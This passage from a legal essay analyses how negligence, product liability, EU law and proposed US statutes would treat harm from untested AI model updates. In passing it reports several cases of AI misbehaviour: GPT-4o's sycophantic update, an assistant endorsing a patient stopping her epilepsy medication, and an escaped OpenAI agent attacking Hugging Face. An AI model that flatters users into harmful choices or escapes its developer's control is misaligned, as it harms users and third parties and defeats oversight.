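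California judges have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a state trial judge considered Facebook, as a platform connecting its users, more like a service than a product, but did not decide whether its recommendation algorithms might be products. That October, Judge Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims in the state's coordinated social media cases. The following month, a federal judge in California declined to classify the platforms as a whole and examined their features one at a time.

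The feature-by-feature approach suits a dispute over an update because a plaintiff could identify the added sentence or the changed memory setting as the defective feature, without asking the court to classify the whole assistant. The approach works less well for fine-tuning, which can alter an assistant's behavior in every conversation.

The coordinated suits in San Francisco are officially called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, but that name is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service," the National Law Review reported in May 2026. If the California courts agree, the plaintiffs would lose their strict liability claims and have to rely more on negligence.

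### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union has settled much of this by legislation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, counts software as a product. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, says this includes AI systems, whether people run the software on a device, reach it through the cloud or subscribe to it as a service. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive also covers a free assistant if the company supplies it in the course of business.

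The injured person does not have to prove fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. This is close to the American consumer-expectations test, but courts must consider what the public at large is entitled to expect rather than what the particular user expects. They also consider foreseeable misuse, including the predictable behavior of children. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice under the chat window that the assistant makes mistakes would be a weak defense.

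Companies may try to invoke the recital that excludes information, such as media files and e-books, from the definition of a product. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a health column did not make a newspaper a defective product. The column had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. A company could compare its assistant's advice on epilepsy to that column. An injured user could reply that the company's software generated the advice, and that another recital describes a legitimate expectation that designers will prevent software from behaving dangerously. European courts will have to decide where information ends and software begins, much as Conway had to separate expression from design.

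### Defects that arise from an update

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. Article 11 removes this defense for defects due to software, including updates and upgrades, if the software is within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4, a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else. OpenAI and xAI can change their assistants at any time, so they could not avoid liability by arguing that a later change caused the defect.

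The same article covers a defect due to a lack of updates needed to keep a product safe. A company that discovered a dangerous edit and left it in place might therefore be liable on that basis as well, although a recital discusses this rule mainly in connection with cybersecurity, and the directive does not create a general duty to issue updates. (American law on duties after sale is a separate question.)

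Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. According to the recital on this point, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for behavior that causes harm. So OpenAI could hardly defend its April 2025 GPT-4o update by arguing that nobody designed the sycophancy.

An assistant's previous version is less decisive in Europe than in an American design-defect case. Under Article 7, a product is not defective solely because a better one exists, including an earlier or later update, so a company that replaces a warm assistant with a more careful one does not admit that the old one was dangerous. A court can still compare the two versions when it weighs all the circumstances, and it can consider a recall or similar safety measure. A rollback might count as such a measure, but it would not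 create a presumption that the withdrawn version was defective.

Some updates count as substantial modifications. If product safety rules set no threshold, an update qualifies under Article 4 when it meets two conditions. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. Under EU law, the modified product then counts as a new one, put on the market when the company makes the change.

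Turning a homework helper into a medical adviser would probably qualify. The sentence telling an assistant to support users' decisions increases the risk but doesn't change the assistant's purpose, so the question would be whether it changes the assistant's original performance. A looser recital suggests that a change in the product's risk profile is enough, but the article is the binding text.

The definition also affects companies that build assistants on someone else's model. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer, but it can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part its modification did not affect. The model's developer may also remain liable if it authorized the modification. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a feature has arguably authorized the modifications, but the directive does not specifically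 address that arrangement.

### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The company may have to compile documents from information it already has and present them in a form outsiders can understand. In the epilepsy case, the woman might obtain the edited prompt, the record of who approved it and the results of any tests. If the company refused a valid order, the court would presume that the assistant was defective.

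This would require the company to disclose its records, but probably not to produce a test it never ran. The absence of any mention of medicine in those records would itself be evidence.

Courts will also presume a defect if the claimant proves that an obvious malfunction caused the damage, or that the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that damage. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar malfunction rule for American negligence law. The European Union's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. Grok's praise of Hitler may have been as obvious a malfunction, but a friendly answer about epilepsy medicine would be a less clear case.

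Another presumption could help claimants more in cases about assistants. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal link to the damage, the claimant need only show that the defect or link is likely. A recital gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and mentions claimants who would otherwise have to explain an AI system's inner workings. The court must also presume causation when the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind that defect typically causes. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

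A lack of testing matters most to the development-risk defense, under which a company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the company knew, and it applies as long as the company controls the product. If twenty test conversations would have revealed that an assistant encouraged patients to stop treatment, the defect was discoverable and the defense should fail. The defense is more plausible for behavior that emerged only in rare conversations that no available method would have found.

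Member states may abolish or limit this defense. According to a survey by the law blog Inside Privacy, updated in June 2026, Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden had chosen to keep it, some with exceptions. Finland's draft law did not include it.

### Compensable harm

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. Someone with a diagnosed depressive illness could therefore sue without a physical injury, a claim that would have failed under the New York rule in *De Leon*. The directive also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the data is used even partly for work. Only natural persons can claim.

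Purely financial loss is not covered, so the person who spent their savings on a soggy cereal cafe would be no better off in Europe. A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. Its liability is also not reduced when a third party helped cause the damage. This could matter after a shooting, but the victims would first have to prove that the assistant was defective and had contributed to the attack. If the injured user was at fault, the court may reduce or refuse compensation.

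Fault-based claims continue under each country's own law. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some of those claims easier, but it withdrew the proposal, and the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

### Which versions the directive reaches

Member states have to apply the new rules from December 9, 2026. The rules cover products that companies put on the market or into service after that date, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. The literal wording leaves it unclear which rules cover products released on December 9 itself. A product enters the market when a company first makes it available in the EU, a rule that is hard to apply to an assistant that changes every few weeks.

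If a company launches an assistant in November 2026 and makes a small edit to its system prompt in January 2027, the assistant would seem to remain under the old rules. A substantial modification in January would bring it under the new rules, because the company would then be putting a new product on the market. A newly released model would presumably count as a new product too. The new directive might therefore not cover an injury caused by a single untested sentence in the prompt, even though such sentences can do serious harm.

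An injured user could argue that the edit is a separate piece of software, first supplied by the company in January. The definition of a product supports this argument, but one recital groups updates with components of a product, and another provides that an ordinary update does not restart the ten-year limit on claims. Courts will have to decide whether the argument succeeds. Under the 1985 directive, the user would also face the old uncertainty about whether software is a product.

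Not every country will be ready to apply the directive. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed their legislation by July 2026, and twelve other states, including Germany, had drafts (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*). The Bundestag was due to vote on October 8 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The German rules apply to apps, software and AI systems from December 9 (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

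Austria is late in implementing the directive. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on December 4 that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament, although consultation on a draft had ended on November 12. A private person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a company, so an Austrian user would have to rely on existing law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The directive does not apply in England, but CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* notes that Northern Ireland also has to implement it by December 9.

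### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would go beyond product law. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review in 2027, he argues for treating the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then pay for harm resulting from the dangerous nature of their systems, even if they had been careful and the systems had no identifiable defect.

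Weil sees a weakness in negligence law, which requires a plaintiff to name a precaution that the company should have taken. If nobody yet knows how to make advanced models reliably safe, there may be no such precaution, and injured people would bear the losses from a risk that the developer chose to run. Weil argues that strict liability would give developers a reason to look for precautions that no court would think of, and to consider whether to release a system at all.

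He would add punitive damages to cover the risk of catastrophes too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Suppose a model causes a $1 million accident, and the evidence shows that its developer also ran a one-in-a-thousand risk of a $100 billion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster was $100 million. The developer could not have paid in full if the disaster had happened, so a court could use the smaller case to make the developer pay for the risk.

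Under the Restatement (Third), an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so Weil can argue that developing them is uncommon even though using an assistant is not. When the complaint is about an untested change, it is harder to show that the danger remains despite reasonable care. The woman with epilepsy says that an afternoon of testing would have prevented her injury. If she is right, reasonable care would have controlled the risk, and her case is one of negligence. Weil's proposal is more persuasive for harm that good testing would have missed.

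### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it accounts for benefits to people outside the lawsuit, and he applies the same reasoning to misuse. Under strict liability, a developer might have to pay for crimes its model helped with while receiving almost none of the value of the model's other work.

Weil also considers companies that could go bankrupt after causing mass harm. Economists have long recognized that negligence sometimes gives such companies a better incentive to take care than strict liability does. Suppose a company worth $1 billion is about to release a change with a 2 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. A $15 million test would reduce the chance to 1 percent and satisfy the duty of reasonable care. Under strict liability, the test isn't worth running, because the company can pay at most $1 billion and the test only reduces its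 expected payments from $20 million to $10 million. Under negligence, a company that runs the test owes nothing, so it saves the full $20 million. The example depends on a court correctly identifying the test as reasonable care, which Weil doubts courts can do for advanced AI.

Ramakrishnan objects to product liability in particular because it fits products better than procedures and pays special attention to consumers. An update might please users while making an assistant more willing to help them harass or defraud other people. Jurors who focused on what consumers expect could miss that danger. However, the risk-utility test leaves more room to consider it, and many states let injured bystanders bring product claims.

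Product law also has gaps, which Ramakrishnan lists as the storage and transmission of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), open-source release, private access and a developer's internal use. These gaps matter less for ChatGPT or Grok, because their developers offer the changed assistants to the public. They matter more when the company has not released the agent that does the damage, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

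## The case for fixing testing duties by statute

Under both negligence and product liability law, a court decides after an injury how careful a company, or how safe its product, should have been. A legislature could settle part of that question in advance by requiring certain tests before a company changes an assistant. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on AI safety, and members of the US Congress have proposed several more. But most of these laws and bills deal with catastrophes, and few would require a company to check what an assistant tells patients about their medicine.

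### Deciding after the injury

Jurors usually consider an update years after its release. Fathom, an organization that promotes independent checks on AI companies, argues that negligence law therefore sets the standard of care too late and leaves it to people without expertise. It says a juror would find it hard to decide which evaluations a company should have run ten years earlier, when the field was new and messy. The technology will have changed so much by the time of the verdict that companies may learn little from it about what to do next.

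Verdicts can also be inconsistent. Suppose a company runs 20 test conversations about health before editing its assistant, and the edit injures one patient in Ohio and another in Texas. An Ohio jury could find that 20 were enough, while a Texas jury could find that the company should have run 500. Neither verdict would bind the other state's courts, and the engineers wouldn't know how many test conversations to run before the next edit.

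Liability also works as a deterrent only if companies judge their own risks sensibly. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare the problem to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. If ten companies consider the same risky update, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to release it. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that expects no injuries, but a mandatory test applies regardless of what the company expects.

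Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the best form of tort liability, now thinks liability alone is inadequate. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature and that we should rely on tort law instead. He writes that highly dangerous capabilities have since begun to emerge, and he considers rules set in advance urgently necessary.

His main worry is that liability discourages companies from looking for problems. If a company runs twenty test conversations about epilepsy medicine and three go badly, those transcripts could appear in court. Skipping the test avoids creating that evidence, and the omission can count against the company only if a plaintiff persuades a jury that a careful company would have run the test. A law that requires the test removes this advantage of skipping it.

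Ramakrishnan also suggests ways for legislatures to change liability itself. A developer that loses an injury case could owe extra damages if it had not hired competent, independent evaluators to look for risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, a developer could owe a penalty for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer was using. If extended to ordinary injuries, a rule like the second would fit OpenAI's April 2025 update well, because Anthropic had a sycophancy evaluation more than two years earlier. Ramakrishnan doubts, though, that such changes would fully remove developers' incentive to avoid looking for risks.

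### Rules that age or protect incumbents

A detailed testing law can go out of date quickly. If a legislature had required developers in 2023 to test answers about self-harm one prompt at a time, GPT-4o would have passed despite its lower score in longer conversations, and OpenAI could have cited its compliance in court. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, says in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work" because the technology moves faster than any law.

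Companies may also help write the laws that regulate them. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a single agency is easier to lobby than courts in many states, although companies have long influenced tort law too. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticizes the draft as a victory for the company's business interests and warns that it could forestall stronger regulation. Established developers can also afford a large testing program more easily than new ones can.

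A statute can protect small companies by exempting them. The House version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, reserves many of its duties for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. These thresholds make the bill less likely to entrench incumbents, but they also leave out companies such as DPD and Air Canada, whose customer service chatbots can do harm after an update even if the companies do no frontier research.

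A legislature can keep rules current by imposing a general duty and letting an agency fill in the details. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a new official in the Commerce Department to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year. Licensed private organizations would assess the largest developers. Fathom prefers this arrangement because the assessors could update their methods without waiting for Congress.

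A testing statute would still need enough skilled people to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar proposal, points out that a rule against releasing unassessed models is effective only if the government's testing center can keep up with releases. It also suggests that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Keeping up would be much harder if the rule covered every prompt edit, since a company may make several in a day.

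### Negligence per se

A law requiring testing can help an injured person even if only the government can enforce it. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, violating a safety law can establish breach of the duty of care. The plaintiff then doesn't have to persuade jurors that a careful company would have taken the precaution, because the legislature has already required it.

The classic American case is *Martin v. Herzog* (1920). A man was driving a buggy at night without the lights that a New York statute required, and a car struck it and killed him. The state's highest court held that an unexcused failure to use the lights was negligence in itself, so jurors could not treat it as a minor lapse. (The negligence was the dead man's own, and it counted against his widow's claim.)

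California's version, in section 669 of its Evidence Code, has four conditions:

- The defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation.
- The violation caused the injury.
- The injury resulted from the kind of event that the law was meant to prevent.
- The injured person belonged to the group that the law was meant to protect.

If the plaintiff proves all four, the court presumes that the defendant failed to take due care. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

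Suppose California required companies to test how a consumer assistant handles conversations about health before they edited its system prompt. The woman with epilepsy could use the skipped test to establish breach, because the law would be meant to protect patients from bad medical answers. She would still have to prove that the test would have prevented her injury.

The third condition is often the hardest to meet. In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), an English shipowner had not installed the livestock pens that the law required, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the court rejected the claim because the law was meant to stop disease from spreading. Similarly, a law that requires tests for help with biological weapons would not support a claim by someone harmed by an assistant's bad advice about medication.

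Breaking a licensing rule may not be enough to prove negligence either. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical license did not show that he had treated his patient carelessly. A developer that released a model without government approval could make the same argument, especially if the government would have approved the update.

States also differ on how much a violation proves. Some courts treat it as conclusive unless the defendant has an excuse, and others only as evidence for the jury. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a company can use full compliance with regulations as evidence of care, but courts usually treat regulations as a minimum unless the legislature has decided otherwise.

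### The laws and bills compared

The table compares ten laws and bills as they stood in early December 2026. For the three newest federal proposals, it relies largely on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Law or bill | Status | Test before a behavior change? | Can an injured person sue under it? | Effect on ordinary injury claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
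| SB 53 (California) | In force | No fixed test; large developers must follow their own published framework | No | Leaves them in place |
| SB 243 (California) | In force | No | Yes | Leaves them in place |
| AB 316 (California) | In force | No | Creates no new claim | Removes one defense |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much like SB 53 | No | Leaves them in place |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties for general-purpose models in force | For some changes to the most powerful models | No | Leaves national law in place |
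| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill | No | Yes | Displaces only conflicting state law |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Evaluations of advanced models | Yes, for some harm to third parties | Keeps stronger state laws |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, since revised | July text: a public report, for some changes | No | Revised version keeps stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Approval before an advanced model's release | No such right reported | Keeps stronger state laws |
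| RISE Act | Senate bill | No; requires disclosure | No | Blocks some claims |

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report on each new or "substantially modified" model before or when they release it, and large developers must include their assessments of catastrophic risk.

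The law doesn't define a substantial modification, and a large developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a change is big enough to need a report. OpenAI called its April 2025 update fairly subtle and could plausibly have concluded that it didn't need one. But if a developer promises in its framework to test every update before release, skipping that test breaks the law.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the dangers the law lists, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. An update that caused seizures in 1,000 patients a week would not qualify, because each seizure would be a separate incident and bad medical advice is not a listed danger. Only the state's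 attorney general can seek the law's penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For the same reasons, the woman with epilepsy would have little chance of using a violation to establish negligence per se.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature revised it to follow California's law closely, so it has much the same limits. Large developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act gives injured people no right to sue. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring published safety frameworks, and both laws require them. A published framework is useful because it shows outsiders what a company intends to test, but it leaves much of the choice of tests to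 the company.

California's SB 243 is more relevant to the suits over ChatGPT and suicide. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give humanlike answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A company may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

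The law has no specific provision on updates, but it applies every day that the chatbot operates. If new training made a chatbot encourage suicide and the company had let its protocol lapse, the family could sue under SB 243 and also claim negligence per se. Their case would be harder if the protocol still existed on paper but the update had made it ineffective, because the company could argue that it had maintained the protocol. The company might also deny that a general-purpose assistant is a companion. The law would not help the woman with epilepsy, since the required protocol concerns self-harm.

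AB 316, also from California, is broader and simpler. It bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out an argument like Air Canada's, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The law creates no duty to test, and defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault. The word "modified" is useful in a suit over an update because it also covers a deployer that fine-tuned someone else's model.

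### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer than any of these laws to requiring a test before an update. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke bad behavior, to find and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

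A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how a company can comply. OpenAI signed all of it, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Before releasing a model, a signatory assesses the model's systemic risks and writes a report for the EU's AI Office. It must update the report if it has reason to think its earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because further training has changed what the model can do. If the reason is a change the company made deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing that change.

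This rule can apply to a fine-tuned update to an existing model, but only if the update undermines the earlier conclusion about systemic risk. The company first judges whether it does, and an employee who adds one sentence about being supportive is unlikely to consider the question.

The definition of systemic risk is also wider than California's definition of catastrophe. It includes foreseeable harm to public health that can spread at scale, and it does not require that 50 people be harmed in one incident. A regulator could argue that an assistant with hundreds of millions of users creates such a risk when it starts endorsing their medical decisions. The company would reply that systemic risks must come from a model's most advanced capabilities, and that flattery is not one of them. The code focuses on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

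The Act has stricter testing rules for high-risk systems, such as some AI used in hiring or medical devices, and substantially modifying such a system can require a new assessment before release. Those duties do not yet apply, and they would usually not cover an ordinary consumer assistant.

The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Injured people cannot claim compensation under the Act, but a violation may support a claim under other laws. German law, for example, allows damages for breach of a law meant to protect the injured person, much as negligence per se does in the United States. Courts would have to decide whether the Act's rules on general-purpose models are meant to protect individual users.

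### Proposals in Congress

Binding federal rules made little progress in 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, while leading companies signed a voluntary accord on model safety with President Trump.

The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would help individual plaintiffs the most. It would create a federal product liability claim for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. A company that used another developer's model could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system. The bill would not require testing, but a developer's failure to test could help a plaintiff prove that the design was careless. Neither chamber is known to have voted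 on it.

The FRONTIER Act is mainly about catastrophic risk and defines it much as SB 53 does. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that members from both parties introduced it on July 23, and that it went to two House committees. Under the July text, a significant change in how a developer deploys a model is a substantial modification if the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are a new fine-tuning capability, the release of a model's weights and a new feature. A developer would have to publish a report, with the results of any such assessments, before or when making the change.

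A new tone of voice resembles none of those examples. The official in charge would have 180 days to write more precise criteria, but the law would still apply only to changes that affect catastrophic risk, so it probably would not have covered GPT-4o's flattery. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, has since revised the bill, which Hashim and colleagues consider the least prescriptive of the three main proposals.

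Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Its effect on untested changes would depend on whether an updated assistant counted as a new release. If it did, OpenAI would have needed approval for all five of its GPT-4o updates. The rollback of the April update might have needed approval too, unless the law let a company restore a previously approved version.

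The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. An outline came out two weeks before the draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, wants companies to show that "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

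Trahan has drafted a separate liability bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic risks the same day (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Both proposals would help a company like Hugging Face, which an escaped OpenAI agent attacked. They seem less useful to the woman with epilepsy, because she was using the assistant herself.

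### Safe harbors

Some legislators would rather offer developers a safe harbor, a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. The developer would have to publish the model's specifications and known limits, and would lose its immunity for reckless or deliberate misconduct. The bill is not known to have left committee.

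The RISE Act rewards disclosure with immunity but does not require testing. A developer would have 30 days after releasing a new version to update its documentation, so it could ship an untested change and keep its immunity while doctors relied on the old description. If the woman's neurologist had asked the assistant and passed on its answer, she might have had a claim only against the neurologist. Because she asked it herself, the bill would not affect her case.

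An early version of California's SB 813, which stalled in 2025, would instead have given developers a defense against some injury claims if they held a certificate from a state-approved private organization. That would give companies a reason to test, but a certificate describes only the version that the organization examined. If an employee later edits the system prompt, people will be using a version that the organization hasn't examined. A safe harbor for assistants would need to specify which edits end the protection.

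Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary even of conditional liability shields. A company protected from lawsuits once it meets a fixed standard has less reason to do better, and testing practice could stop improving while the science is still young. They more firmly oppose unconditional immunity modeled on Section 230.

### Whether federal law would displace state claims

Negligence is state law, so Congress could preempt, or displace, it. Federal law can do this expressly, through a clause in the statute, or by implication, when federal and state law conflict. An express clause has the most effect if it covers judge-made law as well as statutes.

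In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. A critique published by the Senate Commerce Committee argued that such a ban would also have blocked wrongful death and product liability suits, because the Supreme Court treats common law as a form of regulation. The Court's decisions are more mixed. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a ban on different state "requirements" for medical devices covered negligence claims. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a ban on any state "law or regulation" about boat safety did not cover such claims. The proposed AI ban also used the phrase "law or regulation."

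Later bills have been narrower. In June 2026 a draft called the Great American AI Act included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal framework proposed up to then, but thinks it would do more harm than good because it preempts state laws.

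Ordinary negligence law would probably survive under such a clause because it applies to every activity. It would probably also survive under the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, another federal proposal, which the National Law Review says would expressly preserve common law while displacing state rules on catastrophic risk.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act took a similar approach. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that states could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The summary names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as targets, but the bill would preserve generally applicable laws and laws protecting minors. ARI, an advocacy group, objected that state laws would lose force immediately, while the private assessors meant to replace them would take years to establish.

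A plaintiff's negligence claim could survive such a clause but become weaker. If federal law displaced SB 53, she could no longer use a violation of it to establish breach and would have to persuade the jury that the precaution was necessary.

Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main proposals from late 2026 preempts stronger state laws, but a defendant could still argue that a state claim conflicts with federal approval. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver claimed that Honda was negligent in selling a car without an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraints, so the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted her claim, even though the statute expressly preserved common law liability.

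The MONITOR Act would raise this problem most directly, because a regulator would approve a model before release. A developer might argue that a jury could not hold it liable for releasing a model the government had approved. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). The Food and Drug Administration had approved a drug's label, but the Court let a patient's failure-to-warn claim stand because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning on its own. A developer that remained free to add a safety instruction, or to run more tests than the regulator required, would be in a similar position.

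### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Union tried to make negligence claims easier without setting a testing duty. The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, alongside its reform of product liability. The directive would have applied to fault-based claims under national law.

Under the first part, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Since most consumer assistants are not high-risk, this part would seldom have helped someone suing over an update.

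The second part would have let courts presume a causal link between the company's fault and the system's output. The claimant would have had to prove that the company breached a legal duty meant to protect against the damage, and that the output caused the damage. It also had to be reasonably likely that the breach influenced the output. For systems that were not high-risk, the court would have applied the presumption only if it considered the link excessively difficult to prove. The company could have rebutted the presumption.

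In the epilepsy case, the woman would first have had to identify a legal duty that the company had breached, such as a duty to test. The court could then have presumed that the breach led to the assistant's bad answer, so she would not have had to show how one sentence in the prompt changed the model's reply. But the presumption would have covered only the link between the breach and the answer, so she would still have had to prove that she stopped taking her medicine because of the answer.

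The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement between the member states and the European Parliament. Several governments and many companies thought the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough, and the Commission was trying to reduce the burden of its digital laws. Axel Voss, the German member leading Parliament's work on the directive, objected that companies would face a patchwork of national rules. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal that October.

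## How much testing reasonable care requires

Almost none of these statutes would specify how thoroughly a company must test an ordinary update, so courts will mostly have to decide that. A plaintiff can always argue that the company should have tested more, but the jury has to decide whether the particular test she proposes was worth running, given what the company knew or should have known when it released the change.

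### The burden of a precaution and the risk it removes

The best-known method comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, two men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines of a barge, the *Anna C*, in New York Harbor. The barge then broke loose and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nobody noticed the leak because the bargee, the man employed to look after the barge, had gone ashore the evening before. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

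The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss because the bargee was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is careless if B is less than P multiplied by L.

Hand used the formula, without putting figures into it, to explain why no general rule could say when a bargee must be aboard. A storm or a crowded harbor increases the danger, but a bargee has to go ashore sometimes. Hand held only that this owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, in a harbor where wartime crews were constantly moving barges.

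The danger of a behavior change varies just as much. An edit that makes an assistant use fewer exclamation marks needs little testing, while an instruction to support whatever users decide needs a lot. Similarly, OpenAI's vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, told reporters that the company's requirements for safe development vary with the level of risk, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

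Jurors rarely see the formula, although the Restatement (Third) lists the same three considerations. Hand himself wrote in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that the burden was the only one of the three that could ever be measured, though often it could not be measured either.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an assistant has 500 million weekly users, and an update is expected to cause one more serious injury a week for every 50 million users, or 10 in total. If each injury costs $5 million, the expected loss is $50 million a week. A $2 million test that would prevent 60 percent of that loss saves $30 million in the first week, so skipping it is careless.

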